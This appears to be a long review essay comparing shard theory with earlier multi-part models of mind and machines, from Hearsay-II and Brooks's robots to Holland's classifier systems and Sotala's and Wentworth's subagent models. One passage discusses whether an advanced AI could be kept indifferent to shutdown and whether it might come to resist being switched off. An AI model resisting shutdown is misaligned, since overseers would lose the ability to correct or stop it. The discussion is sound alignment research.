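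Kim and colleagues also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The models' reasoning still began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes how a system thinks without having to become its goal. It also suggests that Newell and Minsky were too pessimistic about learning from final results alone, at least for a model already trained on a great deal of human writing. That writing contains many arguments, so the models already had examples of this style to draw on.

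The voices have personalities and fields of expertise, and they argue in English, while Minsky's agents are too simple to understand one another. Minsky even avoided the word "community" for the parts of a mind because he didn't want to suggest that a mind resembles a group of people. The voices are more like the "sub-persons" in the 1976 draft that he and Papert abandoned, which Singh quotes. In that draft, the sub-persons' conversations really happen.

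Agents of Minsky's kind would have to be in the network's internal activity, not in the text it writes. When Kim and colleagues strengthened the surprise feature, a wider range of features related to personality and expertise became active, even after they controlled for text length. But one of these features responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. That feature might belong to a part with its own job, or it might only help the model choose its words.

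## Machines built from competing specialists

Hardly anyone implemented Minsky's theory, but engineers built working machines from specialised parts that compete. Some wrote every part by hand, while others let rewards shape the parts or decide which ones survived.

### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Hearsay-II, a program from Carnegie-Mellon University with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. To understand speech, a program has to get from sounds to syllables, then to words and phrases, and it can make mistakes at every stage. If it can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", it has four possible versions of the phrase "till Bob rings". *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes how the team divided the work among 13 programs called knowledge sources.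 One guessed syllables from sounds, and another predicted which words could come next.

The knowledge sources communicated only through a "blackboard", a shared store of guesses about the sentence, each rated from 0 to 100. Whenever a new guess gave a knowledge source something to work on, the system added that job to a queue. A scheduler estimated how much each waiting job would help and ran the most promising one. When someone asked "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the blackboard also held the incorrect phrase "Are Reddy or", with a fairly high rating of 79. The search stopped at the 38th step, when no serious alternatives to the correct sentence remained.

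In its final test, Hearsay-II misunderstood two of 23 new sentences from one speaker, or about 9 per cent. In a separate experiment, the word-for-word error rate was 29 per cent with the scheduler and 48 per cent when the system instead ran every available job in rounds, which also took more than twice as long.

Competition only helped where the ratings were fairly accurate. The first list of candidate words included only about three-quarters of the words the speaker had said, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among the 20 or so that competed with it. When the team let the best-rated guesses direct the search at this stage, the results got worse, so they made the program finish with sounds and syllables before moving on to phrases. Any mind that lets its parts bid for control could have the same problem if the bids are inaccurate.

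HARPY, another program from the same university, used the same specialists as Hearsay-II to divide the sound into segments, but had no separate specialists for words or grammar while it ran. Its designers combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and HARPY searched for the path through it that best matched the sounds. On the same task it misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences, using about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues think this was partly because HARPY could keep more possibilities open. But HARPY also had better rules for how words run together, and its designers had spent more time correcting its faults. The comparison therefore shows only that understanding these sentences didn't require separate specialists for words and grammar, not that a single network is always better.

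Hearsay-II needed good specialists as well as a blackboard. In January 1976, an earlier set of specialists, called knowledge sources, used the same framework and got more than 90 per cent of sentences wrong, with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The system's success later that year depended on better specialists, whose knowledge people had mostly put in by hand.

### Brooks's layers

The specialists in Hearsay-II produced conflicting interpretations of what someone had said, but a robot's parts can also call for conflicting actions. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a robot needed one system for sensing, one for planning and one for carrying out the plan. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by task instead. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching anything, the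 second makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Brooks listed five more levels for later, from making maps to reasoning about how objects behave.

The builders test the bottom layer thoroughly and then never change it. A higher layer can read the signals on a lower layer's wires and replace them with its own, which Brooks called suppression. For example, the bottom layer alone would drive the robot straight away from an obstacle. The wandering layer models each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, four times as strong at half the distance. It adds these forces to a pull in the direction the robot is wandering and sends the result in place of the bottom layer's command. If the higher layer sends nothing in time, the bottom layer's command goes through and the robot still avoids the obstacle.

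The parts share no memory, and some messages between them get lost. Even so, the robot could wander around laboratories and computer rooms that nobody had rearranged for it. Brooks also wanted the importance of a goal to depend on context. If a robot inspecting a railway track hears a train, getting off the track matters more than looking at the last ten sleepers, but the robot still has to keep its balance. In this design, the engineer decides in advance which signals replace which others.

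Brooks (1990) presented the approach as another way to build artificial intelligence, but it worked much better for avoiding chairs than for planning. A robot can sense a chair but not the result of a plan it hasn't carried out. To choose between two routes, it has to compare where they lead, and replacing signals on a wire doesn't let it do that. Each new layer also interferes with the inner workings of the layers below, so its designer has to understand all of them. During the 1990s many robot builders settled on the compromise in Gat's title, with one layer for fast reactions, one for putting actions in order, and a slow planning layer that restored the world model Brooks had tried to do without.

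### Pandemonium

Brooks's layers did not learn, but nearly thirty years earlier, Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, had described a machine that could improve its own parts. He called these parts demons and arranged them in four levels. In the version that reads letters, the lowest demons store the image. Feature demons each look for something simple, such as a vertical line. Above them, each letter has a demon that adds up the features relevant to that letter and shouts the total. The decision demon at the top picks the letter whose demon shouts loudest.

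Suppose the P demon gives a vertical line a weight of 2, a loop 2 and a diagonal leg −1, while the R demon gives them weights of 1, 1 and 3. A P has a line and a loop, so the P demon shouts with a loudness of 4 and the R demon with a loudness of 2. An R also has the leg, so the P demon shouts at 3 and the R demon at 5.

The weights may be poor at first. A person tells the machine the right answers, and it makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that improve its score. If no letter demon gives a feature much weight, the machine replaces the demon that detects that feature with an altered copy of a useful demon or a combination of two useful ones. The designer therefore doesn't need to know beforehand which features matter. Selfridge also thought nearly independent modules were easier to modify than a machine whose parts all affect one another.

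According to Oxford University Press' *Pandemonium*, the model became famous partly because scientists later found that the primate brain has a similar structure in some important ways. The evidence for this came from research on brains, since a machine's success at reading letters couldn't show how brains are structured.

### Holland's economy of rules

Pandemonium gets immediate feedback on whether its answer was right. But an animal may have to take several actions before it gets a reward, and then work out which of them helped. The computer scientist John Holland designed classifier systems to deal with this problem. A classifier system is a collection of if-then rules that QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems* calls a "brain as a competitive economy".

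Each rule has a strength, which works like money. The rules that fit the current situation each bid a fixed fraction of their strength, and the highest bidder acts. It passes its bid to the rule that acted just before it and receives any reward its action brings. Holland called this method the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire.

Suppose a simulated animal has one rule for walking to a tree, one for climbing it and one for picking the fruit, which brings a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength.

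| After trial | Walking | Climbing | Picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Many | about 500 | about 500 | about 500 |

On the first trial, the picking rule pays 10 and receives 50, while the other two rules each pay 10 and get 10 back. On the second trial, the picking rule pays 14, so the climbing rule gains 4. The climbing rule can then pay 10.4 on the third trial, which gives the walking rule its first small profit. Eventually every rule pays 50 and receives 50. The values stored by a model-free rat follow the same arithmetic, with a learning rate of 0.1.

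A classifier system also removes weak rules from time to time and makes new ones by recombining strong ones. This could remove the walking rule, which is hardly stronger after three trials than when it started, although the animal would never reach the fruit without it. In a longer chain, the first rule would wait even longer for its share. Grefenstette (1988) addressed this problem in long sequences in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*. One solution is to divide each reward among all the rules that have acted since the previous reward. The walking rule would then gain strength immediately, but so would any useless rule that happened to act on the way, much like the infant's random twitches in Udell's example.

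Holland's rules have more in common with shards than Brooks's layers do, because each rule applies in certain contexts and grows stronger through reward. But the rules are very small, and the bucket brigade doesn't group the rules about fruit into a larger part that wants fruit.

### Robots that learn when to act

In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) added learning to a six-legged robot controlled by separate behaviours, such as swinging a leg forward. Engineers wrote the behaviours, but each one had to learn when to become active by finding the conditions in which acting made positive feedback most likely and negative feedback least likely. The robot learned to walk using a trailing wheel that gave positive feedback when it moved forward and switches on its belly that gave negative feedback when it fell.

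In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the same method on a simulated four-legged robot, but the robot never learned to walk without falling over. The earlier success probably depended a lot on the robot's six-legged body, as well as on the learning method. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and stand steadily on the other three, while a four-legged robot that lifts two will usually topple.

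A robot with several goals needs to decide which one to pursue. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) gave each goal its own model-free learner and let the learners compete for control of the body. Each learner assigns a value to every action, so it can also calculate how much it would lose if another learner chose the action. Humphrys argues in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that most designs waste this information.

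A house robot might have one learner for its battery and another for cleaning. Say the battery learner assigns a value of 10 to going to the charger and 9 to going to a dirty carpet, perhaps because there is another charger near the carpet. The cleaning learner assigns 1 to the charger and 6 to the carpet. If the robot follows the highest value, it goes to the charger. But the battery learner would lose only 1 if the robot went to the carpet, while the cleaning learner would lose 5 if it went to the charger. If the learner with the most to lose decides, the robot cleans the carpet first and charges nearby, which is more sensible.

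This rule always gives the same answer as adding up the values when there are two learners and two options, but with more learners it may not, because one large loss can outweigh several smaller ones that add up to more, as with the shopper's sweets, health and money shards. Both rules also depend on the learners using the same scale. If an engineer made the reward for cleaning ten times as large, the cleaning learner would win far more often, even though nothing in the house had changed.

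### One learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether having separate learners is useful at all. It simulated an animal on a grid with four resources, such as food and water, one near each corner. The animal could see only the squares around it. It had an internal level for each resource, which rose when it stood on a square containing that resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 a step. All four levels started at 0.5, and the animal had 30,000 steps to learn to bring them to 5 and keep them there.

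One version of the animal had a single neural network, whose reward depended on all four levels together. The other had four networks, each with a reward that depended on one level. At every step, the program added up the values the four networks gave to each move and usually took the move with the highest total. To make the comparison fair, Dulberg and colleagues gave both versions about 1.09 million adjustable numbers and the settings that had worked best for the single network.

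A learning program usually has to try random moves at first, or it may stick with the first thing that works. The single network did better when it had more steps of random moves, up to 10,000. The four networks did at least as well as the best single ones with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the networks made one another explore. For example, when the animal is very hungry, the food network moves it to the food corner, and the water network also learns what is there.

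Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20. The four networks kept managing the other three levels, while the single network was badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover. This may be partly due to how the researchers calculated the single network's reward. They raised each level's distance from 5 to the fourth power, added up the results, took the square root, and rewarded the network by how much this number fell. Suppose one level rises from 3 to 4 while the others stay at 5. The reward is √16 − √1 = 3. If another level is stuck at 20, the same improvement earns √(50,625 + 16) − √(50,625 + 1), or about 0.03. If the reward had been based on the plain sum of the squared distances, the stuck level would not have reduced the single network's reward for improving the others.

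The formula also affects how the four networks settle conflicts. For a single level, it amounts to squaring the distance from 5. Raising a level from 1 to 2 is therefore worth 16 − 9 = 7 to its network, while raising it from 4 to 5 is worth only 1. The most urgent need usually has the most influence, but only because the researchers chose a formula with that effect.

Minsky had worried that an animal controlled by its strongest need would spend its life walking between food and water. Dulberg's animal, which added up its needs, kept all four levels steady, but the ten-step walk from one corner of the grid to the next lowered each level by only 0.04. The networks also discounted future rewards so steeply that a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflicts between the present and the distant future. Another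 weakness is that each network estimates a move's value as if that network will also control every later move, which is often false.

The same team published a larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), using a variety of environments. Separate networks again explored without outside help, coped better when the environment changed, and kept doing well as the number of needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of research on how bodily needs guide learning, includes this study as an extension of the usual approach, in which a single reward combines all the needs.

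### What a working machine proves

Brooks's robot wandered safely around a laboratory without a central planner, and in Dulberg's simulated animal, four learners shared a body with none of them in charge. These examples help answer the homunculus problem because engineers know exactly how simple the parts are.

Neither machine proves that brains work the same way. Hearsay-II and HARPY understood the same sentences by very different methods, and people may use a third. Dulberg and his colleagues suggest that the advantages of separate learners may explain why people have so often described themselves as having multiple selves. They may be right, but their argument has the same weakness as the one for massive modularity, which is that a useful design isn't necessarily the one that evolved.

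Behaviour can also appear to have a more complex cause than it does. In a simulation called *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a dot moves around a screen under the control of three subagents, each with the goal of reaching a green circle, and a fourth with a mild aversion to a red one. The dot goes round the green circles, sometimes doubling back. If the programmer makes the aversion strong enough, the dot never reaches the top green circle again, although one subagent still has that goal. This looks like a phobia, and a therapist might ask what had happened to the dot near the red circle, but the only cause is that the programmer changed a number.

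To learn about people, researchers have to compare the machine with them. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes one method, in which researchers estimate from a person's actions how rewarding each goal seems to be, train an artificial agent with those rewards, and check how closely it behaves like the person. A model with separate learners would gain real support if it predicted people's choices in new situations better than a single learner did. Even then, another arrangement of parts might predict them just as well.

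We can also learn less about arbitration from these machines than it first seems, because people wrote the rule for settling conflicts in every one of them. Hearsay-II used a formula for priorities, and Brooks used fixed wiring. Pandemonium picked the loudest demon, Holland's system the highest bid, Humphrys's the learner with the most to lose, and Dulberg's the largest sum. Learning often changed how strongly a part competed, but not the rule for comparing the parts. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) complained that methods for choosing between goals usually needed a lot of design and adjustment, and that few people had tried to make machines learn them.

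Small details of such a rule can make it fail. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes a system that prefers the module with the highest predicted reward. If all predictions start at 0 and every outcome is a penalty, a module's prediction falls below 0 once it has been used. The system then prefers untried modules and may choose the worst of them. The designers also had to prepare all the modules in advance, so the system did badly if none of them suited the task. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing their simple sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each need. That would make arbitration partly learned, but someone would still have to choose the new learner's reward.

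Nobody writes a rule for settling conflicts between the parts of a large neural network, so if its parts compete, training must also have produced whatever settles their conflicts. Even Dulberg's single network might have developed separate circuits for food and water. Researchers could check by switching off small groups of its units. If switching off one group made the animal neglect water but still look after its other needs, the network would contain a specialist that nobody had designed.

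## Subagent models in AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers developed plural models before shard theory. Two such models appeared in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. Kaj Sotala described how the parts of a human mind might work, and John Wentworth argued mathematically that a system can have sensible preferences without a single goal.

### Sotala's subagents

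Sotala's series *Multiagent Models of Mind* begins by criticising the view of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals. The *Sequence introduction* (2019) calls this view a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. Someone who assumes a single agent will blame irrational behaviour on biases in reasoning, when it may come from disagreement between parts of the mind.

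In Sotala's model, subagents share information through a global workspace, an idea from consciousness research. Many processes run at once outside awareness, and whatever is conscious is available to all of them. The workspace is much like Hearsay-II's blackboard. Subagents compete to change both its contents and what the body does.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) gives the example of checking social media when bored. A "habitual" subagent responds to boredom by bidding to pick up the phone, since doing so has often led to something interesting. A "goal-directed" subagent compares likely outcomes and may bid to let the mind wander instead, since that used to produce more ideas. At first the habit usually wins before the person notices. With practice, another subagent learns to detect the intention to reach for the phone, which gives the goal-directed subagent a chance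 to bid. If letting the mind wander turns out to be pleasant, reinforcement builds a new habit that can eventually win without help.

A subagent can also influence the others indirectly. Sotala quotes a story in which Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem and kept going by imagining that a rival called Professor Challenger was about to solve it. Minsky explained that the agency for work couldn't switch on anger directly, so it used a thought that would provoke it.

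Sotala thinks the basal ganglia select the winning bid, as in Guyenet's account of the lamprey. A bid carries more weight if past rewards have strengthened it or if the concern behind it is important in the situation. It may also carry more weight if the subagent making it has predicted accurately in similar situations. This last idea extends Daw and colleagues' rule for choosing between habits and goals to any number of subagents.

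On this account, akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) is a disagreement between subagents. A person keeps checking their phone because the mind as a whole isn't convinced that stopping would be better. This explanation would be impossible to refute if the only sign of being unconvinced were that the person didn't stop. But Sotala also lists circumstances that should make a habit hard to change, such as when the benefits of changing come late or the person has only read about them. Researchers could measure these circumstances beforehand and predict which habits people will give up. A correct prediction wouldn't show that the mind has several subagents, though, because a single learner would also be slow to give up a reliable reward for a doubtful one.

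IFS had put Sotala off because it sounded unscientific, and he tried to rebuild it from mechanisms that already existed in machine learning. A robot can't safely learn by trial and error which mistakes would destroy it, so its designer could add a system that recognises situations resembling past disasters and overrides the robot's ordinary planner. In IFS terms, the memory of the disaster is an exile and the override is a protector.

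Sotala shows how protectors can accumulate by imagining a boy, Eric, who learns at home that disagreeing with people is dangerous and develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. Some still ask, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

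A critic on the forum objected that ordinary learning could explain Eric's behaviour without parts, because anything that takes pain away gets reinforced. Saying yes stopped his parents' anger, staying at home stopped the requests, and exhaustion got him excused. Sotala replied that the subagents in the model are hardly more than this. Each one tries to achieve or prevent something by sending content to consciousness, and learns from whether it worked. This reply avoids the homunculus problem, but it also means that Eric's three protectors could just as well be called shards.

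### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's argument is about what alignment researchers should expect of a very capable AI. Many had assumed that it would maximise a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. One reason is that agents with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a mushroom pizza for pepperoni, another to swap pepperoni for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for mushroom. After all three swaps, they have the pizza they started with and three pence less. Competition or training should tend to eliminate agents like this.

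In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argues that an agent can avoid such cycles without having a single utility function. For example, a committee of two must choose between A, B, and A+, a slightly better version of A. The first member assigns utilities of 1 to A, 2 to A+ and 3 to B. The second assigns 3 to both A and A+, and 1 to B. The committee switches from one option to another only if at least one member gains and neither loses.

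| Proposed move | First member | Second member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A+ | +1 | 0 | Accepted |
| A+ to A | −1 | 0 | Vetoed |
| A to B | +2 | −2 | Vetoed |
| B to A | −2 | +2 | Vetoed |
| A+ to B | +1 | −2 | Vetoed |
| B to A+ | −1 | +2 | Vetoed |

No series of moves can take this committee through a losing cycle, because every move it accepts raises its members' total utility, and returning to the start would lower that total. But no single utility function describes its choices. The committee has no preference between B and A, or between B and A+, so the function would have to give B the same value as both, yet it must also give A+ a higher value than A. The committee isn't indifferent between A and B either, since it keeps whichever it has, while an indifferent agent would be willing to swap one for the other and back again.

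Economists call preferences with gaps like these incomplete. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, although it may need more than two members. This includes some preferences that depend on how the agent got where it is. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. Financial markets have a similar hidden state, because the trades a market accepts depend on which of its traders have the money.

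Wentworth suggested that people behave roughly like a committee of utility maximisers, because their choices depend on their past. If an AI could work out a person's preferences from a complete map of the brain's connections, he would bet on it finding several optimisers that negotiate, rather than one.

The mathematics shows that a committee could make the same choices, but this doesn't support that bet by itself, because a brain might make them in some other way. Fudenberg and Levine's formula similarly fits either two selves or one. The committee is also more consistent than many people. A drinker who pours the whisky away every morning and buys another bottle every evening keeps paying to return to where he started, which the committee would never do. Wentworth could reply that the morning and the evening are different states. But if every change of mood or date creates a new state, nobody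 ever returns to the same one, and the theory can't rule out any behavior.

### What the members could agree in advance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded Wentworth that the committee was making a mistake. Soares (2023) recounts the conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

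Suppose one trade would make the first member gain 3 and the second lose 1, and another would do the reverse. The committee vetoes both. If it accepted both, each member would gain 2. Even if only one of the trades will come up, and each is equally likely, each member can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 from an agreement not to veto it. Members who look ahead should therefore make such an agreement before they know which trade is coming.

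The same reasoning applies to A, A+ and B. Suppose the committee will hold A and be offered B on 60 occasions, and will hold B and be offered A+ on 30 others. With vetoes, the committee turns down every offer. The members could instead agree to accept B on a random half of the 60 occasions and A+ on all 30 of the others. They would then end up with B as often as before, but with A+ instead of A 30 times. The first member gains 30 in total and the second loses nothing.

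Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like these are unstable because the committee's members have a reason to close them. Once they do, the committee acts like a single utility maximiser.

This conclusion matters for whether people could switch off an advanced AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving an AI no preference between running for a short time and running for longer, so that it would have no reason to resist being shut down. This gap in its preferences has to survive small changes to the options, as the committee's does when A is improved to A+ and it still won't give up B. But if agents tend to close such gaps, the AI might not stay safe to switch off.

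Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the mistake, not the gaps. An agent that looks ahead can accept B because it knows A+ will follow, and still have no general preference between A and B. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed A+, so it has no reason to change. This seems right about what an agent would do for itself, but Wentworth and Lorell also point out that evolution or training could close the gaps from outside. They list other conditions, including that the members have similar beliefs about which offers are coming. If the second member thinks A+ will never follow B, that member will refuse to sign.

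Parts of a brain may not be able to make agreements. In the dialogue, Wentworth remarks that the pancreas and the thalamus are not going to start trading energy, and Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up available gains. People do seem to manage some internal agreements, such as Ainslie's personal rules. The committee with vetoes may therefore describe people best where they have failed to make a rule.

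Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit, who both work on AI safety, have since studied the general question of how agents can be made of other agents. A company and its employees each act on their own goals, for example, and Kulveit wants mathematics that describes how each level affects the other. Ngo has proposed understanding an agent as a coalition of parts that both cooperate and compete. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, from a research programme under Ngo, looks for exact correspondences between markets and reinforcement learning. The paper is presented as part of a line of work that goes back to Holland's classifier systems. So far this research is mostly theoretical, and it can't establish whether the parts of a brain or a trained network deserve to be called agents.

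### Why shards are not full subagents

Pope and Turner describe shards as "not full subagents". In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (December 2022), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan contrasted shards with the subagents in models such as Wentworth's, where each subagent maximises its own utility function. A shard doesn't have to be rational and may be active in only a few situations. But shard theory requires every shard to come from past reinforcement, while a subagent's utility function can come from anywhere.

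Shards also mostly don't make plans. Chan uses Pope and Turner's example of a baby with a juice shard. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to lead the baby's planner to plans that end in juice, reinforcement makes the shard more likely to bring up that memory. If drawing attention to a nearby juice pouch would work better but has never happened, the shard is no more likely to try it than anything else, whereas a committee member would choose whichever method worked better.

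Another difference is that subagents might each have their own picture of the world. When a reader asked about this, Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards have no private world model, and said the phrase "not full subagents" was meant to avoid suggesting a crowd of homunculi. Sotala doubted that shards share everything. People who are upset remember bad things about their lives more easily, so different shards may have access to different memories. The memory that licking juice tasted sweet is already a tiny world model, and it is separate from the memory of adults teaching the child to say "thank you".

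The goal-directed rats provide some evidence for a shared model, since they learned about a food in their home cage and used that knowledge at the lever. Sotala's point about mood could still be right if shards share a world model but each retrieves only part of it.

A few shards may plan, and Chan reports that shard theorists expect these to take over. For example, if a health shard steers someone away from the sweet shop, the sweets shard doesn't become active, so no reward strengthens it and it gradually loses influence. Chan was unsure whether the outcome would look more like some shards seizing power or like shards merging. Merging would be closer to the agreements in *Why Not Subagents?*, but only shards that can foresee later trades could make such agreements.

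In January 2023 Sotala replied to Chan that the subagents in the 2019 series already worked much like shards. Like shards, they could be inactive most of the time, reinforcement affected which of their bids won, and the habitual ones mostly carried out learned strategies without planning. Some only appeared to plan. For example, if a person's anger has often caused harm and feeling confused has happened to block it, reinforcement will strengthen the confusion until there seems to be a subagent that wants to keep the anger down.

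Chan agreed that the two models had a lot in common and said that Sotala's was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models Chan usually thought about. The contrast with shard theory therefore holds for Wentworth's committee but not for most of Sotala's subagents. Chan still found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase, because the word "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala had begun to doubt the term too while writing the series, and had drifted towards "subsystems" or "parts".

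## What shard theory adds: an account of how the parts form

If most of Sotala's subagents already worked much like shards, Pope and Turner's main contribution must be their explanation of how the parts form. Their longest example is a baby who learns to want juice.

### From a reflex to a plan

At first the baby has hardly any picture of the world. It waves its arms, some juice ends up in its mouth, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever the baby's brain had just been doing. After enough sips, the baby reflexively grabs a pouch of juice and drinks when it sees one in front of it.

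Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and hear, which requires no reward. Soon its world model can represent a juice pouch that is out of sight. Suppose the baby happens to turn round when there is juice behind it. It sees the pouch and grabs it by the old reflex, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. The next time its world model places juice behind it, the baby is more likely to turn. This step matters most because the baby can't see the juice when it starts to turn, so it is acting on a belief about where the juice is.

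Simple planning can develop in the same way. The baby can already predict what a movement will bring into view, so a rule such as "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it" needs only one new link. Rewards strengthen that link when the rule works. By now the baby has other shards too, perhaps one for being near friendly adults. If it turned towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back to the juice, it would get neither, so learning should gradually remove this dithering. The shards now bid on plans, and the baby ends up with plans that take several shards into account.

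On this account, the shard comes to aim at juice because the baby was thinking about the pouch and how to reach it when the reward arrived. As in Turner's pizza example, there was no thought about reward to strengthen. The child may learn about reward signals years later in a biology lesson, but by then its shards favour plans that lead to juice, play or company, and stimulating the reward circuit directly leads to none of these.

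This argument gives stronger grounds for thinking that the shard isn't about reward than for thinking that it is about juice. The baby also notices a sweet taste just before the reward, and the taste predicts reward more reliably than the pouch, which may be empty. So the shard could just as well be about sweetness. Shard theorists accept that some shards are about sensations and expect most to be about things in the world, but they have no rule for predicting which kind a given history will produce.

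### One reward in numbers

A very small policy shows how a reward can create an influence that depends on context. Describe each context by a list of numbers, *x*, scaled so that its length is 1. Multiplying two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results gives their overlap, which is 1 for identical contexts and 0 for contexts with nothing in common. The policy has a single list of weights, *w*, and it reaches for whatever is in front of it with probability

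*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*x*))

If reaching brings a reward *r*, a standard policy-gradient method changes the weights as follows:

new *w* = *w* + *αr*(1 − *p*)*x*

Suppose all the weights start at 0, so the probability of reaching is 0.5 everywhere. With a step size *α* of 1 and a reward of 1, the first rewarded reach adds 0.5*x* to the weights.

| Next context | Overlap with the rewarded one | New *w*·*x* | Probability of reaching |
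|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Similar | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

By Pope and Turner's definition, this policy now has a very weak value, since a past reward influences its decisions in some contexts and not in others. The reward appears in the formula for changing the weights but not in the formula for choosing an action, so the policy can't be pursuing reward. It can't be pursuing juice either, because it has no concept of juice.

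*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes an initial puzzle about why an agent trained on reward would only repeat what had earned reward before. It explains that policy-gradient methods store behaviours instead of working out the best action each time. A second puzzle was why behaviour would split into separate shards at all.

The toy policy gives only a partial answer. Suppose it also earns a reward for reaching in a second context. If the two contexts are unrelated, each reward changes the weights in a way that affects behavior only in its own context, and we can naturally speak of two shards. If the contexts overlap by 0.4, the probability of reaching rises to about 0.66 in both. The policy still has one list of weights, and we can't tell from it whether there are two shards that help each other or a single broad one.

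The toy policy leaves out most of what makes the juice story interesting. It has no world model, so it can't turn round for juice it doesn't see. It makes one kind of choice and is rewarded at once, so it needs no arbitration and credit assignment is trivial. The overlaps between its contexts are also fixed, whereas a child or a large network learns how to represent its situation, so two contexts can become more alike without any reward. A comment in *peligrietzer's Shortform* suggests that changes in an agent's predictions can "outpace" ordinary credit assignment, because they alter the contexts on which credit assignment acts. The rats that fell ill after eating pellets in their home cage pressed the lever less as soon as they returned to it, whereas the toy policy would have kept pressing until pressing itself brought a penalty.

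### How much of this is new

The four questions from the start make it easier to compare shard theory with its nearest relatives.

| Account | What are the parts? | How do they form? | What settles conflicts? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie | Interests | Each is learned because it obtained a particular reward | The highest expected reward, after discounting for delay | Preferences that don't reverse as rewards get closer |
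| Minsky | Agencies made of simple agents | From inborn needs, remembered successes, and goals learned from parents | Agents inhibit each other, or another agency takes over | A stranger's scolding changing a child's goals as much as a parent's |
| Mischel and Shoda | Beliefs, feelings, goals and plans | From learning, genes and temperament, by no definite rule | Units activate or suppress each other | If-then profiles that aren't stable |
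| Holland | If-then rules | The system recombines strong rules, and rewards change their strength | The highest bid | As a design for a machine, failure to learn |
| Sotala | Subagents | Mostly by reinforcement, including relief from pain | Bids, weighted by past reward, importance and perhaps accuracy | Habits being just as easy to drop when the benefits come late |
| Pope and Turner | Shards | By reinforcement of the thoughts and acts that preceded a reward | Bids for plans, by no definite rule | Strong values unrelated to anything in the past that was rewarded |

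Before 2022, there were therefore already models in which the parts depend on context, grow stronger through reward and compete through bids. Holland had an exact rule for the bids, which Pope and Turner do not.

Ainslie comes closest to shard theory's account of how the parts form. Picoeconomics explains that genes came to program kinds of reward instead of particular choices, and that reward selects whatever process it follows. Like Turner, Ainslie warns that reward in this sense means the power to select, not pleasure. But Turner denies Ainslie's claims that options compete by how much reward a person expects from them and that people are "creatures whose only job is to forage for reward".

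An experimenter could test the disagreement with an artificial agent that plans and has learned to predict its own rewards. Suppose the agent gets evidence that juice will no longer trigger any reward, although nothing else about juice has changed. If the agent works as Ainslie thinks people do, it should lose interest in juice at once. If it has a juice shard, it should keep seeking juice until the shard weakens. This would reverse a devaluation test by removing the reward and leaving the object unchanged.

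Like Minsky, Pope and Turner ask how a child comes to want new things, but they don't adopt his special mechanism for learning goals from parents. They go further than Sotala mainly by tracing how one part could develop from a reflex into something that influences plans as the world model grows.

### The dispute over originality

In the best-known complaint about shard theory, a reviewer on the forum argued that nearly everything true in Pope and Turner's essay had appeared before, mainly in work on predictive processing and on minds made of several agents. The reviewer thought the new claims were confused, citing "naive" intuitions about reinforcement learning and the claim that genes can't reach learned values. The reviewer also credited the essay with introducing catchy names and getting many people, including some at AI companies, to think about human values, but worried that the names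 would make older research harder to find. That is a reasonable worry, since someone who searches for "shards" won't find the experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever.

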